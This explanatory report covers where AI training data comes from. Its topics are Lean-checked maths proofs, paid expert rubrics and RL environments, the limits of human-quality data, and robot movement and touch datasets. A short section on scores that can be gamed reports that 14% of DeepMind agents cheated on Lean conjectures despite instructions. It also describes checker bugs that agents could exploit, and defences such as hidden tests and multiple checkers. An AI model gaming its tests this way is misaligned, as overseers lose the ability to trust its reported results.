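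*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions. That is about 6% of the problems attempted, close to the success rate in the example above. With so many failures, it matters how well the solutions are checked. By Leech and colleagues' count, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

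In November Alpöge published a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge, an expert, contributed much more than a prompt. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he describes choosing two ideas to combine and the right setting for them, after which Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that one number theorist thinks the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. AI also supplied part of the background, since Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind the proof begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

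These proofs required no new observations of the physical world, but they all depended on mathematics that people had already written. Experts also guided the work on the Riemann proof for months, and it is hard to tell whether their guidance was necessary or only sped it up.

### Tasks that no program can check

The proof checker Lean can check whether a proof is right but not whether the theorem was worth proving. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*, Patel and Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown maths videos, discuss group theory, the study of symmetry. It grew out of Évariste Galois's work around 1830. The French academy rejected Galois's papers, and another mathematician recognised their value only about twenty years after his death. Physicists didn't use the theory to predict quarks until the twentieth century. A training reward for inventing a useful concept might therefore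 arrive a hundred years after the invention. Patel adds that a benchmark and a training environment are basically the same thing, so a skill that nobody can score is also hard to train.

Sanderson suggests rewarding theories that explain more with fewer concepts, though he doesn't think this would be easy. Davidson says AI systems can write detailed marking schemes and then use them to grade attempts. That might work for many office tasks, but grading with a marking scheme also produces errors, probably at a much higher rate than checking with Lean. If a scheme passed 20% of bad answers and only 5% of attempts were good, nearly four fifths of the accepted examples would be bad.

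The other hope is that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that can't be checked. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, considers the possibility that models could solve the hardest maths problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proofs are weak evidence either way, because they show ability only in mathematics.

### Scores that can be gamed

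A model trained against a score may learn to get the score without doing the task. DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 conjectures written in Lean, and 14% cheated despite instructions not to, according to The Next Web. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spate of bugs that researchers found that year in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Breitner, who works on Lean, hasn't seen an agent exploit such a bug without being asked to.

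The remedy is to use several checkers that are unlikely to share a flaw. Lean's developers now compare 36 of them, and Breitner built one that has been formally proved correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the Lean and Mathlib communities ran several checkers written in different programming languages on the Riemann proof. They also used two tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved the standard statement of the hypothesis and not an easier one. Someone still had to check that the standard statement meant what mathematicians intended.

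This works well for mathematics, but few other fields have a checker as strict as Lean's. For ordinary software, developers can hide some tests from the model and add new ones when they discover a trick, but someone has to keep looking for tricks.

### The human-quality ceiling

Filtering text and paying experts improve data mostly by capturing skill that people already have. These methods can raise data quality to the level of the most skilled people but not much beyond it, a limit that Davidson calls the human-quality ceiling. Getting past this ceiling requires AI systems to construct better examples themselves, which takes a lot of compute.

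Davidson expects this to slow progress but not stop it, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. He also argues that the slowdown is about the same at every stage. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so progress still accelerates. In many areas the best data is already close to the ceiling, and Davidson notes that if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect must be small.

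Evidence from fields where results can be checked supports him. DeepMind trained one version of AlphaGo Zero's network on games between strong human players. That version predicted professionals' moves better than the version that learned by playing itself, but the self-taught version was beating it within a day of training.

A more recent example is the Riemann proof, which had 17 million lines in Alpöge's Lean version. Five days later, a group at Anthropic working with Claude released a version with about 76,000 lines, which passed every check (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A proof more than 200 times shorter is probably a better example to learn from, and Lean could confirm that nothing essential was missing.

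Davidson's assumption of a constant handicap is less convincing where people must check the model's work. A good historian can reliably mark a student's essay but has more trouble ranking the work of equally good colleagues. If a model wrote better history than any historian, the people checking its work would make more mistakes as it improved, and the handicap would grow with each step.

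## What data must people still supply, and how fast can it be collected?

AI companies pay tens of thousands of people to demonstrate skilled work and to judge how well models do it. Many of them find this work through Mercor, which recruits professionals such as doctors, lawyers and bankers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of AI models, and that it pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors.

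In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026), says the company's network has more than five million experts. Only a small part of that network is working at any time. In Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Foody reports a total of 2.5 million expert hours for the second quarter of 2026. About 5,000 people working full time would supply that many hours.

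There are no good statistics for the whole market. *Feeding the machine*, a feature from late 2025, gives rough estimates of more than $10 billion in spending that year, most of it by about five companies. These companies spend far more on compute. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is more than 14 times Mercor's revenue from all its customers in the same months.

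凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows a woman it calls Katya, who lost her content-marketing work to AI and then took a job on Mercor training it. Several hundred people on her project wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what makes an answer good. One question took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the result.

Developers call such a list a rubric, and it can be more useful to them than an ideal answer, which gives a model only one example to imitate. Another model can use the rubric to grade thousands of attempts during reinforcement learning.

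Pay varies a lot with skill. The advertisement that led Katya to Mercor offered at least $45 an hour for copywriting, while PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering attorneys $400.

### Building an RL environment

For office work, developers increasingly want RL environments in which a model practises on copies of ordinary software. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI's newsletter, give the example of a copy of Excel. Each task in this environment consists of an instruction, such as summarising a table of sales by region, and a grader that compares the model's spreadsheet with a correct one. One copy can support hundreds of tasks.

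In a talk, Foody explained how Mercor built a legal environment. A lawyer from a large firm writes a scenario based on a real project, then outlines everything that would be in the files, down to individual emails and messages. AI models help fill in the contents, and Mercor loads them into copies of Google's office programs. In the example Foody showed, a model has to search these files and work out how one oil company's maximum liability compares with another's.

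The lawyer also writes the rubric, which is the hardest part because a model can go wrong in dozens of ways. To test a rubric, Mercor has a model attempt the task ten times and scores every attempt. People and AI agents then check whether the better attempts scored higher.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, adds a price for copies of simple websites, of which OpenAI has bought hundreds.

| Purchase | Reported price | Source |
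|---|---|---|
| One task with its grader | Usually $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| A copy of a simple website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| A copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive rights to an environment or task | Four to five times the normal price | Barber and Denain |

Most of a task's price is labour. A task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 before any profit. Foody mentions legal tasks at $2,000 each and AI companies that buy 50,000 tasks a month, but companies probably don't often buy that many at that price. One that did would pay $100 million a month, while Mercor's total revenue in June was running at about $167 million a month.

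Buying cheaper tasks may not save money. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task in each training run and uses 500,000 tokens per attempt, at $15 per million tokens. The compute for each run then costs $480. Five runs cost $2,400, which is more than most tasks cost to buy. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits from this argument, but Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) also estimated that the compute for a hard software task costs between $10 and $1,000.

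People also have to keep writing harder tasks as models improve. RL works by comparing better attempts with worse ones, so a model learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always solves. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks with a success rate of at least 2% or 3%. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including at least one success. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

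Foody says models can't yet take over this job because a model that makes a mistake usually can't write a reliable rubric for catching it. It might get half the criteria wrong, which is far too much error for training. Foody's company makes its money from human experts, but the point is plausible, since even a 1% error rate in a checker can fill a training set with wrong answers when the problems are hard. Foody allows some exceptions, such as a weaker model learning from tasks that a stronger one wrote, or an attacking agent testing a defending one in cybersecurity.

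### Are there enough experts?

Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs told Transformer that a shortage of human expertise severely limits how fast companies can build environments, and that if they try to go too quickly, they will "just produce slop."

A founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed doesn't find it very hard to recruit experts but struggles to manage them and check their work. Another interviewee worried about contractors secretly using chatbots to do the work. A third said that many copies of websites are useless because their makers generated them with AI and never fixed the bugs.

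Both accounts could be right about different fields. The United States has more than a million lawyers, so $400 an hour should attract plenty of them. But however much companies pay, the number of people with ten years' experience of attacking language models can't grow quickly. Even in law, someone with similar skill has to review the work, so a company that wants ten times as many good tasks needs roughly ten times as many reviewers.

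### How far does RL training carry over?

The amount of expert data that developers need depends on whether practising one task makes a model better at others.

Mercor, which sells this kind of data, trained an open model, GLM-4.7, on 1,800 professional tasks with about $500,000 of compute. It reports that the model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. The model also did much better on two other tests of professional work, at least one of which doesn't involve searching through files, but improved only slightly on some less similar benchmarks. The results mainly show that training on office tasks helps with other office tasks. They are still encouraging, because a model that had only memorised the 1,800 tasks wouldn't have improved on the other tests.

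One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but do less to improve a model's other abilities. Another interviewee thought demand for such tasks might be shrinking.

Reed thinks the way companies build environments is a sign of weak transfer. Mechanize says an engineer spends a week making one environment to fix one failure noticed in a leading model. Reed also expects that AI companies would have shown by now that RL generalises well, if it did. This evidence is suggestive, but a company might still pay for accounting tasks even if a model had learned most of what an accountant needs from coding practice, because customers care about the few mistakes that remain. Forethought is much more optimistic than Reed about the long run but agrees that generalisation from RL has been fairly limited so far.

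If every occupation needed its own tasks, there would be a lot left to do. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 public benchmarks with a list of 923 US occupations and finds meaningful coverage of only 208. The benchmarks cover 29 of 36 computing and maths occupations but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. (AI companies may have private environments for some of the others.)

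Writing 1,800 tasks for each of the 923 occupations would mean about 1.7 million tasks. At $2,000 each, they would cost $3.3 billion, which the largest AI companies could afford, but producing them at 50,000 a month would take nearly three years. The result would also be disappointing if models did no better in other fields than in corporate law, where they got 26.6% of the work right. And many of the occupations consist mainly of physical work, which can't be taught through tasks in software such as Excel.

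### Research judgement

AI research also depends on judging what to work on, a skill that is hard to score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this for AI safety.

A team had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussions and 68% afterward, counting only revised scores in which the researchers felt strongly confident. The team then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. The team estimates that another researcher would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

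A model sees both proposals and has to pick the one the researchers preferred, so guessing would be right half the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. Opus 5 was near chance, despite being among the strongest models at other work.

With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Almost all the models scored close enough to 50% that luck could explain the difference, and Fable 5 might be only slightly better than chance. The gap between 60% and 77% is less likely to be luck. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, so it may have scored lower on the 92 pairs partly because it gives too much weight to how directly a proposal answers the question. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

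A more basic limitation is that the labels record which proposal researchers preferred, not which would have led to better research. Finding that out would require carrying out both projects, which could take months. By contrast, the agents that Anthropic used to reduce alignment failures could train a small model in about 30 minutes and then check its benchmark scores.

*TasteVal* (2026) had people design experiments and interpret the results, which is closer to real research but takes much more expert time. It recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting, for a total of 96 to 384 hours. At least two people then attempted each task, with the same AI model writing their code.

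*TastyBench* used citations, which are easier to collect, and asked models to predict which papers would gain them fastest. The models did badly, but the researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good judgement.

AI companies have easy access to the researchers they would need to record. Forethought suggests the companies could record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the research process. But a researcher may choose only a few big projects a year, so even a complete record of a company's work would contain few major decisions with known results.

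### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Reed asks how good AI would be at programming, with today's talent and compute, if the internet had never existed. People would have had to write the examples for training, which Reed guesses would have taken tens of billions of hours. At Mercor's recent rate of 10 million hours a year, even 10 billion hours would take a thousand years. Reed thinks people would have to produce the examples for most kinds of work today, because the web contains advice about the work but no record of anyone doing it.

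The comparison probably overstates what a new field needs. A model learning law today already knows English and basic reasoning, but a programming model that started without the internet would also have had to learn these from the specially made examples. Mercor's 1,800 tasks were enough for a clear improvement, and at ten hours each they would have taken experts 18,000 hours.

Some of the missing knowledge is specific to one employer. Foody distinguishes knowing how to do a task from knowing a particular company's systems, policies and standards for doing it. Much of the missing knowledge is about working with other people. When Foody asks people how much of their job requires interacting with others, most answer 60% or 70%, but he guesses that only about 1% of AI tests measure such interaction.

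Experts could record much of that if someone paid them. But Reed argues, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, that other facts don't exist until people act. Suppose a café plans to sell a new drink for $6. Nobody knows how many people will buy it until it goes on sale, because the customers haven't thought about it yet. The same is true of elections and negotiations. A simulator can't supply these facts because its designers don't know them either.

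Human managers can't predict customers perfectly either. An experienced café owner makes a sensible first guess, watches what sells and changes the menu. An AI system could do the job well in the same way, as long as it learned from the results about as quickly as the owner. It could also start from old sales records. A large online shop can test two prices on thousands of customers in a day.

Forethought expects that AI systems will eventually learn on the job this efficiently. Reed doubts that researchers could develop such a learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Reed's argument is strongest where each test is slow or expensive. For example, a candidate who loses a presidential election has to wait years to try again.

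### A thousand people for four months

In an estimate for Forethought, Tom Davidson assumes that the whole world cooperates and that 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head cameras for four months. That would give 4,000 person-months of experience per job, or about 333 person-years. Covering all 923 US occupations would take 923,000 people, about 30 times the roughly 30,000 professionals who Mercor says work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网.

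This could be enough data for a learner as efficient as a person, since few people spend even 50 years in one job, but today's models are much less efficient. Recordings of experts at work are also probably too unstructured for current training methods, as McIntyre told Transformer. Davidson's estimate therefore depends on AI research first producing a much better learning algorithm, one that can handle messy experience as people do. The recordings will also miss some important information, such as what an analyst was thinking while staring at a spreadsheet for ten minutes, or how hard a mechanic gripped a bolt, which a robot would need to know.

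Recording more people speeds up collecting data on rare events, but not on events that unfold slowly. An emergency that happens once in 100 person-years of work would turn up about three times in 333 person-years.

If 1,000 bank officers each approve two five-year business loans a week, four months of recordings will include about 35,000 approvals, but none of those loans will have run its full term. An AI trained on the recordings could learn to imitate the officers, including their mistakes, but it couldn't learn which officers were good at spotting borrowers who would fail in the fourth year. Recording 10,000 officers would give ten times as many approvals and still no five-year results.

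The bank could avoid some of the wait by using loans it made five years ago. Its files would contain each borrower's accounts, the officer's decision and the outcome, but probably not the awkward conversation that made the officer suspicious. The bank also couldn't tell from them whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. To link full conversations to outcomes, it would have to start recording now and wait to see whether the loans are repaid.

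Davidson accepts that some jobs would take longer because only one person does them in a particular way. In those cases, the AI would have to shadow that person like an apprentice.

In an example reported by Transformer, Reed imagines every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, wearing a camera, narrating their work and answering an AI's questions. Reed suspects that developers would need months of recordings just to begin, the first round wouldn't work, and learning to use this new kind of data would take more time. Reed expects such delays to add up to several years.

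Neither Reed's estimate of several years nor Davidson's of four months is based on a trial. The estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Davidson's covers only the recording, and most of Reed's delay comes later, from failed attempts to use the recordings. A company could learn a lot by making recordings in one factory and trying to use them.

### Companies and workers who refuse

TSMC would also have to agree, and it has good reasons to refuse. If an AI company trained a general model on TSMC's methods, rival chip makers could buy access to the result. Davidson notes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Data could also leak. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security incident in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, according to a Wired report relayed by 茄子.

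Davidson first answers that AI companies could pay enough to get the data. A company's data might be worth far more across the economy than the company could earn from it, so an AI developer could offer more than the company's total expected future profits, perhaps in shares. Davidson admits that some chief executives would refuse because they want to run their own business, or would hold out for a better price. Reed thinks the owners of such data have far more power than they realise and should use it.

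Davidson finds a second answer more convincing. The AI company could train a separate version of its model on one customer's data and let only that customer use it. Mercor already makes deals of this kind on a smaller scale, assigning separate teams to some customers and building datasets that only they own. The price of exclusivity also makes sense, because a seller who deals with only one AI company gives up selling the same environment to several others.

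The drawback is that if ten chip makers each keep their own recordings, each company's AI has perhaps a tenth as much data to learn from as it would if they pooled them, and ten teams have to solve the same problems. Davidson agrees that learning would be slower without pooling.

Some companies already cooperate with AI developers and others fight them. Shopify and Stripe have worked with OpenAI on shopping, but Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent.

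The law could also slow data collection. A camera on a doctor's head records patients who never agreed to train an AI, and a bank officer's screen shows customers' accounts. In Germany, employers generally need the agreement of the works council, which represents staff, before they introduce technology that can monitor employees. Davidson doubts that laws on customer data will cause long delays. Companies can remove names from documents fairly easily, but it is much harder to anonymise a recorded conversation without losing what made it useful.

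Employees may also resist training their own replacements. So far, contractors have done such work anyway. Katya, a contractor for Mercor, found it depressing to train a model to do the job she had lost to ChatGPT, but she needed money for rent. Mercor required her to install monitoring software, and the project stopped without warning two days after she started. A nurse or engineer with a permanent job and a union can refuse more easily. Even workers who can't refuse can narrate their work carelessly or leave out the tricks that make them good at it, and an AI company might not notice.

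Davidson expects competition to overcome most of this resistance, because once one company in an industry adopts AI that can do its work, the others will struggle to hold out. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion. Courts and tax offices face no such competition, and they hold some of the records that people would least like to share.

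## Why do robots need data from the physical world, and can its collection be automated?

A robot that folds shirts has to turn sensor readings into motor movements many times a second. Cameras supply images, joint sensors measure the angle of each joint, and some hands also have touch sensors. A model takes these readings and outputs a short sequence of motor commands. A robot with two seven-joint arms and a 22-joint hand on each has 58 joints to control at once. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from the robot-model company Generalist, describes a system that outputs movements at 100 steps a second.

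Developers can get part of the skill from the web. The company Physical Intelligence built *π0* (2024) on a model pretrained on web images and text. That model could already recognise a mug and interpret the words "put the mug in the sink". The company then trained it on recordings of robots at work until it could also output actions. Researchers call the result a vision-language-action model.

The movements themselves are much harder to find online. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) notes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* that YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, including a lot of people cooking and folding laundry. But like most video, these clips don't record the action behind each movement. Software can only roughly estimate the path of a hand, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. More video of the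 same kind would do little to fill this gap in coverage.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. By comparison, the largest robot dataset reported by mid-2025 contained about one year of recordings, and many people and robots working in parallel took nearly a year to make it. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset as large as ChatGPT's training data would take about 100,000 years.

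The K2 Team's largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading 240 words a minute without stopping would need about 90,000 years to read that much.

The second number went out of date within months. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours (31 years) of recordings, with more than 10,000 hours being added each week. By April 2026, Generalist had over half a million hours. At 10,000 hours a week, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years. However, Goldberg was counting recordings that include a robot's motor commands, while Generalist's hours come from people wearing cheap recording devices.

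Most of the figures below are from Pei's (2026) survey of robotic hands, *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*. The Xiaomi figure is from a paper that *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites, and *HumanNet* (2026) describes the largest video collection.

| Dataset | What it contains | Hours | Years of nonstop recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot World | 100 robots steered by people | 2,976 | 0.3 |
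| YUBI | People using two-finger devices | 8,434 | 1 |
| EgoScale | First-person video with estimated hand movements | 20,854 | 2.4 |
| DreamDojo | First-person video | About 44,000 | 5 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Real-world movement recordings | Over 100,000 | Over 11 |
| Ambi Robotics | Warehouse robots handling packages | About 190,000 | 22 |
| Generalist | People wearing recording devices | Over 500,000 | Over 57 |
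| HumanNet | Video of people | 1 million | 114 |
| K2-Horizon's pretraining text, for comparison | Writing | Not applicable | About 90,000 years of reading |

The gap is still enormous, but nobody knows whether a capable robot needs as much data as a chatbot. A five-year-old has been awake for only about 25,000 hours and can already pour juice, open doors and get dressed. These comparisons are as rough as the ones for text, since evolution gives the child a head start and a dishwashing robot needs far fewer facts than a chatbot. The 100,000-year figure is useful as a measure of how little robot data exists, but it is a poor guide to when general-purpose robots will arrive.

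### Three ways to record people

Teleoperation is the most expensive way to collect movement data. A person steers a robot by remote control while a computer records the robot's movements and sensor readings. Each hour of data takes at least an hour of both the operator's and the robot's time, so collecting data faster requires more operators and more robots.

People who operate robots remotely usually can't feel what the robot is touching. Pei describes a user study in which people using a camera-based system failed every attempt at wiping a whiteboard and at typing. Generalist says that delays and poor visibility make teleoperated movements slower and less fluid than normal, and a model that imitates them will move the same way. Some systems now vibrate against the operator's fingers when the robot makes contact. In a test with nine participants and six tasks, one such system raised success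 rates by 2 to 16 percentage points.

Hand-held and worn devices are cheaper because they don't require a robot. A person does the task while holding a gripper or wearing a glove that records the movement, often with a camera at the wrist. Sunday, a company developing home robots, uses a $200 glove shaped like its robot's hand and reports about ten million recordings from more than 2,000 contributors. People using DexWild, another glove system, collected demonstrations 4.6 times as fast as with teleoperation.

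Many of these devices don't record what the wearer feels when handling an object. The RealDexUMI project recorded touch by strapping the robot's own hand, with sensors in its fingertips, to the person collecting the data. The trained robot succeeded in 89% of attempts at eight tasks, and in 70% when the researchers left out the touch data. But the recordings fit only that hand, so a robot with different fingers needs a conversion step, which can introduce errors.

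First-person video is the cheapest of the three, since it needs little more than a head-mounted camera. Software estimates the position of each finger and translates it into joint angles for a robot hand. But the object being held often hides the fingers, and cameras don't measure grip. The robot's success also depends heavily on the translation. In tests of one conversion system, EgoEngine, a robot that learned directly from human video succeeded 3% of the time. The full system, which adds estimated actions and corrects movements in a simulator, reached 51%.

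### Can robots learn dexterity without touch?

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the Roomba maker iRobot, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies training humanoid robots on video are collecting the wrong data. He says that speech recognition, image labelling and language models benefited from technology people had already built to record sounds, pictures and words. We have never had a good way to store a touch sensation and replay it to someone else.

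Touch is also very detailed. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Brooks points to a Swedish experiment in which a woman needs seven seconds to take a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she drops matches and needs about four times as long.

She still lights the match, which suggests that fingertip touch matters more for speed and reliability than for whether the task is possible. But she had a lifetime of practice with normal fingers and could still feel forces elsewhere in her hand.

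Newer experiments support Brooks on the value of touch, but also show that people can record it. The TouchScale project collected 500 hours of touch data from gloves with 880 pressure points per hand, while a real hand has about 20 times as many receptors. An extra stage of training on this data raised a robot's success rate from 22.5% to 57.5% on four tasks involving contact. However, touch data doesn't transfer easily between devices. When the model predicted contact on a sensor it had never used, its predictions overlapped with the real contact areas by only 38%.

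Robots trained mainly on camera data have also done more than Brooks expected. He recommended a list of fifteen household challenges by the roboticist Benjie Holson, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out. Three months later, Physical Intelligence reported in a post called "Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics" that a fine-tuned version of its latest model had solved a series of very difficult manipulation tasks. The company chose and ran the tests itself, and fine-tuning for each challenge is not what Brooks means by general dexterity. Still, the results make it hard to argue that robots trained mainly on vision can only do simple tasks like folding towels.

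### Does more data make better robots?

Until recently, it was unclear whether robots improve predictably with more data, as language models do. One of the first careful tests was *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), from researchers at Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes. They used hand-held grippers to record more than 40,000 demonstrations and then ran over 15,000 trials on real robots.

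Researchers tested the separate effects of variety and quantity by recording 120 demonstrations of pouring water with each of 32 bottles, then doing something similar for placing a computer mouse on its pad. They trained models on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 objects, using between one thirty-second and all of the demonstrations for each object. Each model then had five attempts with each of eight unfamiliar objects. The average score was above 0.8 out of 1 with 8 training objects and above 0.9 with 32. A second experiment varied the rooms instead of the objects. In both experiments, more variety kept improving performance, while extra demonstrations with the same object or in the same room soon made little difference.

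The team then applied the lesson to two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people spent one afternoon collecting data in many places, with a different object in each. Robots trained on this data succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with new objects. That is very little data, but each model could do only one task.

Generalist tested whether the same holds across many tasks. For GEN-0, it pretrained models on different fractions of its 270,000 hours, then gave each one the same further training on 16 sets of tasks, from building with Lego to packing fast food. Generalist found that the error in predicting the next movement followed a power law,

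L(D) = (D_c / D)^α,

where D is the number of recorded movements and D_c and α are constants that depend on the task. Models with a billion parameters stopped improving early, but models with six or seven billion kept learning from the extra data.

At NVIDIA, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, did a similar experiment with first-person video. They pretrained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, then trained each on up to 100 teleoperated demonstrations of tasks such as unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe. The average completion score, which gives partial credit, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000. The error in predicting human hand movements fell along an almost perfectly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the hours:

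L = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln D.

The paper gives D in hours, but that would make the error negative at 20,000 hours, so D must be in thousands. Each doubling of the data then lowers the error by about 0.002. The line would reach zero at around 3 million hours, which is impossible for a real error, so the improvement has to slow down somewhere before that. (The coefficients are rounded, so the true crossing point could be anywhere from 1 million to 15 million hours.)

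*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) held the robot data, the number of training steps and the final demonstrations fixed while increasing first-person video from zero to 7,831 hours in four steps. Success on four tasks rose with each increase, so the gains in such experiments are unlikely to come merely from longer training.

Models trained on human recordings still need robot data, however. Zheng and colleagues got their best results after adding a training stage that used recordings of people (50 hours) and robots (4 hours) doing similar tasks in front of matching cameras. A robot could then learn to fold a shirt with 88% success from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. Models that skipped either the large video dataset or the matching stage failed. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, found that human video improves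 a model more once the model has trained on many different tasks, places and types of robot. Human video is therefore a good supplement for companies that already own a lot of robot data, but probably less useful for those with none.

The amount of robot data needed for each new task is falling quickly. After about an hour of robot data, Generalist's second model, GEN-1, succeeded at folding boxes 99% of the time, compared with 81% for its predecessor and 13% for a version without pretraining. Generalist had both added data and changed its training methods, so the extra data can't account for all of the improvement from 81% to 99%. In August 2026, GEN-1.5 succeeded in 59% of attempts across ten short tasks after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. Five minutes of data per task raised this to 83%.

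Recombining learned skills also reduces the amount of new data robots need. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot folding laundry even though the company had no recordings of that type of robot doing so.

### Variety or hours?

When Zheng and colleagues increased their data from 1,000 hours to 20,000, they also added thousands of new places and objects, so their experiment doesn't show whether the extra hours or the extra variety helped. The 2024 study separated the two and found that variety helped clearly more.

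The Liber-0 model provides similar evidence on a larger scale. Pei reports that its developers kept the number of glove recordings fixed and increased the number of people who made them from 1 to 100. The model's score on robot tasks, using glove data alone, rose from 12.7 to 40.1. They also found that 10,000 hours of glove recordings were more useful than 2 million hours of web video, which is varied but lacks measured hand movements. These results come from a company blog, and the code is not public.

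Generalist likewise says that quality and diversity matter more than volume, but its published evidence is thin. It compared eight pretraining datasets from different suppliers, and prediction error on dexterity tests differed by only about 5% between the best and worst. The company didn't say how many hours of data each contained.

Variety, then, seems to matter more than hours of recording, provided that the recordings capture the movement accurately. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because a company that records 6,000 tasks in 10,000 places will also accumulate many hours. One robot running overnight in a laboratory can't provide that variety, which makes the collection harder to automate.

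### Simulation and generated video

A simulator is the obvious alternative to collecting data in the physical world, because it can run thousands of virtual robots at once and record every movement and force. Simulation works well for walking and flying. Real floors differ from simulated ones, so developers randomly vary friction, weight and motor strength during training. The model has to learn a way of walking that works across the whole range, which usually includes real conditions.

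Handling objects is harder. A grip depends on tiny deformations of the fingertip and on friction that varies across a surface, and Goldberg says that simulators can look realistic while getting these wrong. The resulting loss of performance between simulator and reality is called the sim-to-real gap. For example, OpenAI's robot hand, which solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019, trained on the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated experience, yet it completed only 20% of its attempts on the hardest scrambles.

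Simulators have been more useful for multiplying human demonstrations than for replacing them. In *DexMimicGen* (2024), Zhenyu Jiang and colleagues turned 60 demonstrations into 21,000 by adapting the movements to new object positions in simulation and keeping the versions that worked. A real robot trained on data made this way sorted cans correctly 90% of the time, compared with 0% for one trained only on the original demonstrations. People still had to record those demonstrations, build the simulated scene and write a test for success.

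GEN-1.5 suggests another use for simulation. Generalist recorded a simulated robot doing a task and put the recording in the model's short-term memory, and the real robot then did the task. The model had never trained on simulated data, but it had already learned how real objects behave, so the simulation only had to show what to do. Generalist gives no success rate for this, and the method works for only some tasks. It also depends on the half-million hours of real recordings used to train the model beforehand.

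World models can generate what a camera would show as a robot acts, so developers don't have to program the physics by hand. Joel Jang and colleagues at NVIDIA tested this in *DreamGen* (2025). They trained a video model on recordings of one humanoid robot picking things up and putting them down, then had it generate videos of the robot doing other things, such as pouring or wiping. A second model estimated the robot's movements in each video. Training the robot on the videos and estimated movements raised its success rate at new actions from 11% to 43% in a familiar place and from 0% to 28.5% in unfamiliar ones.

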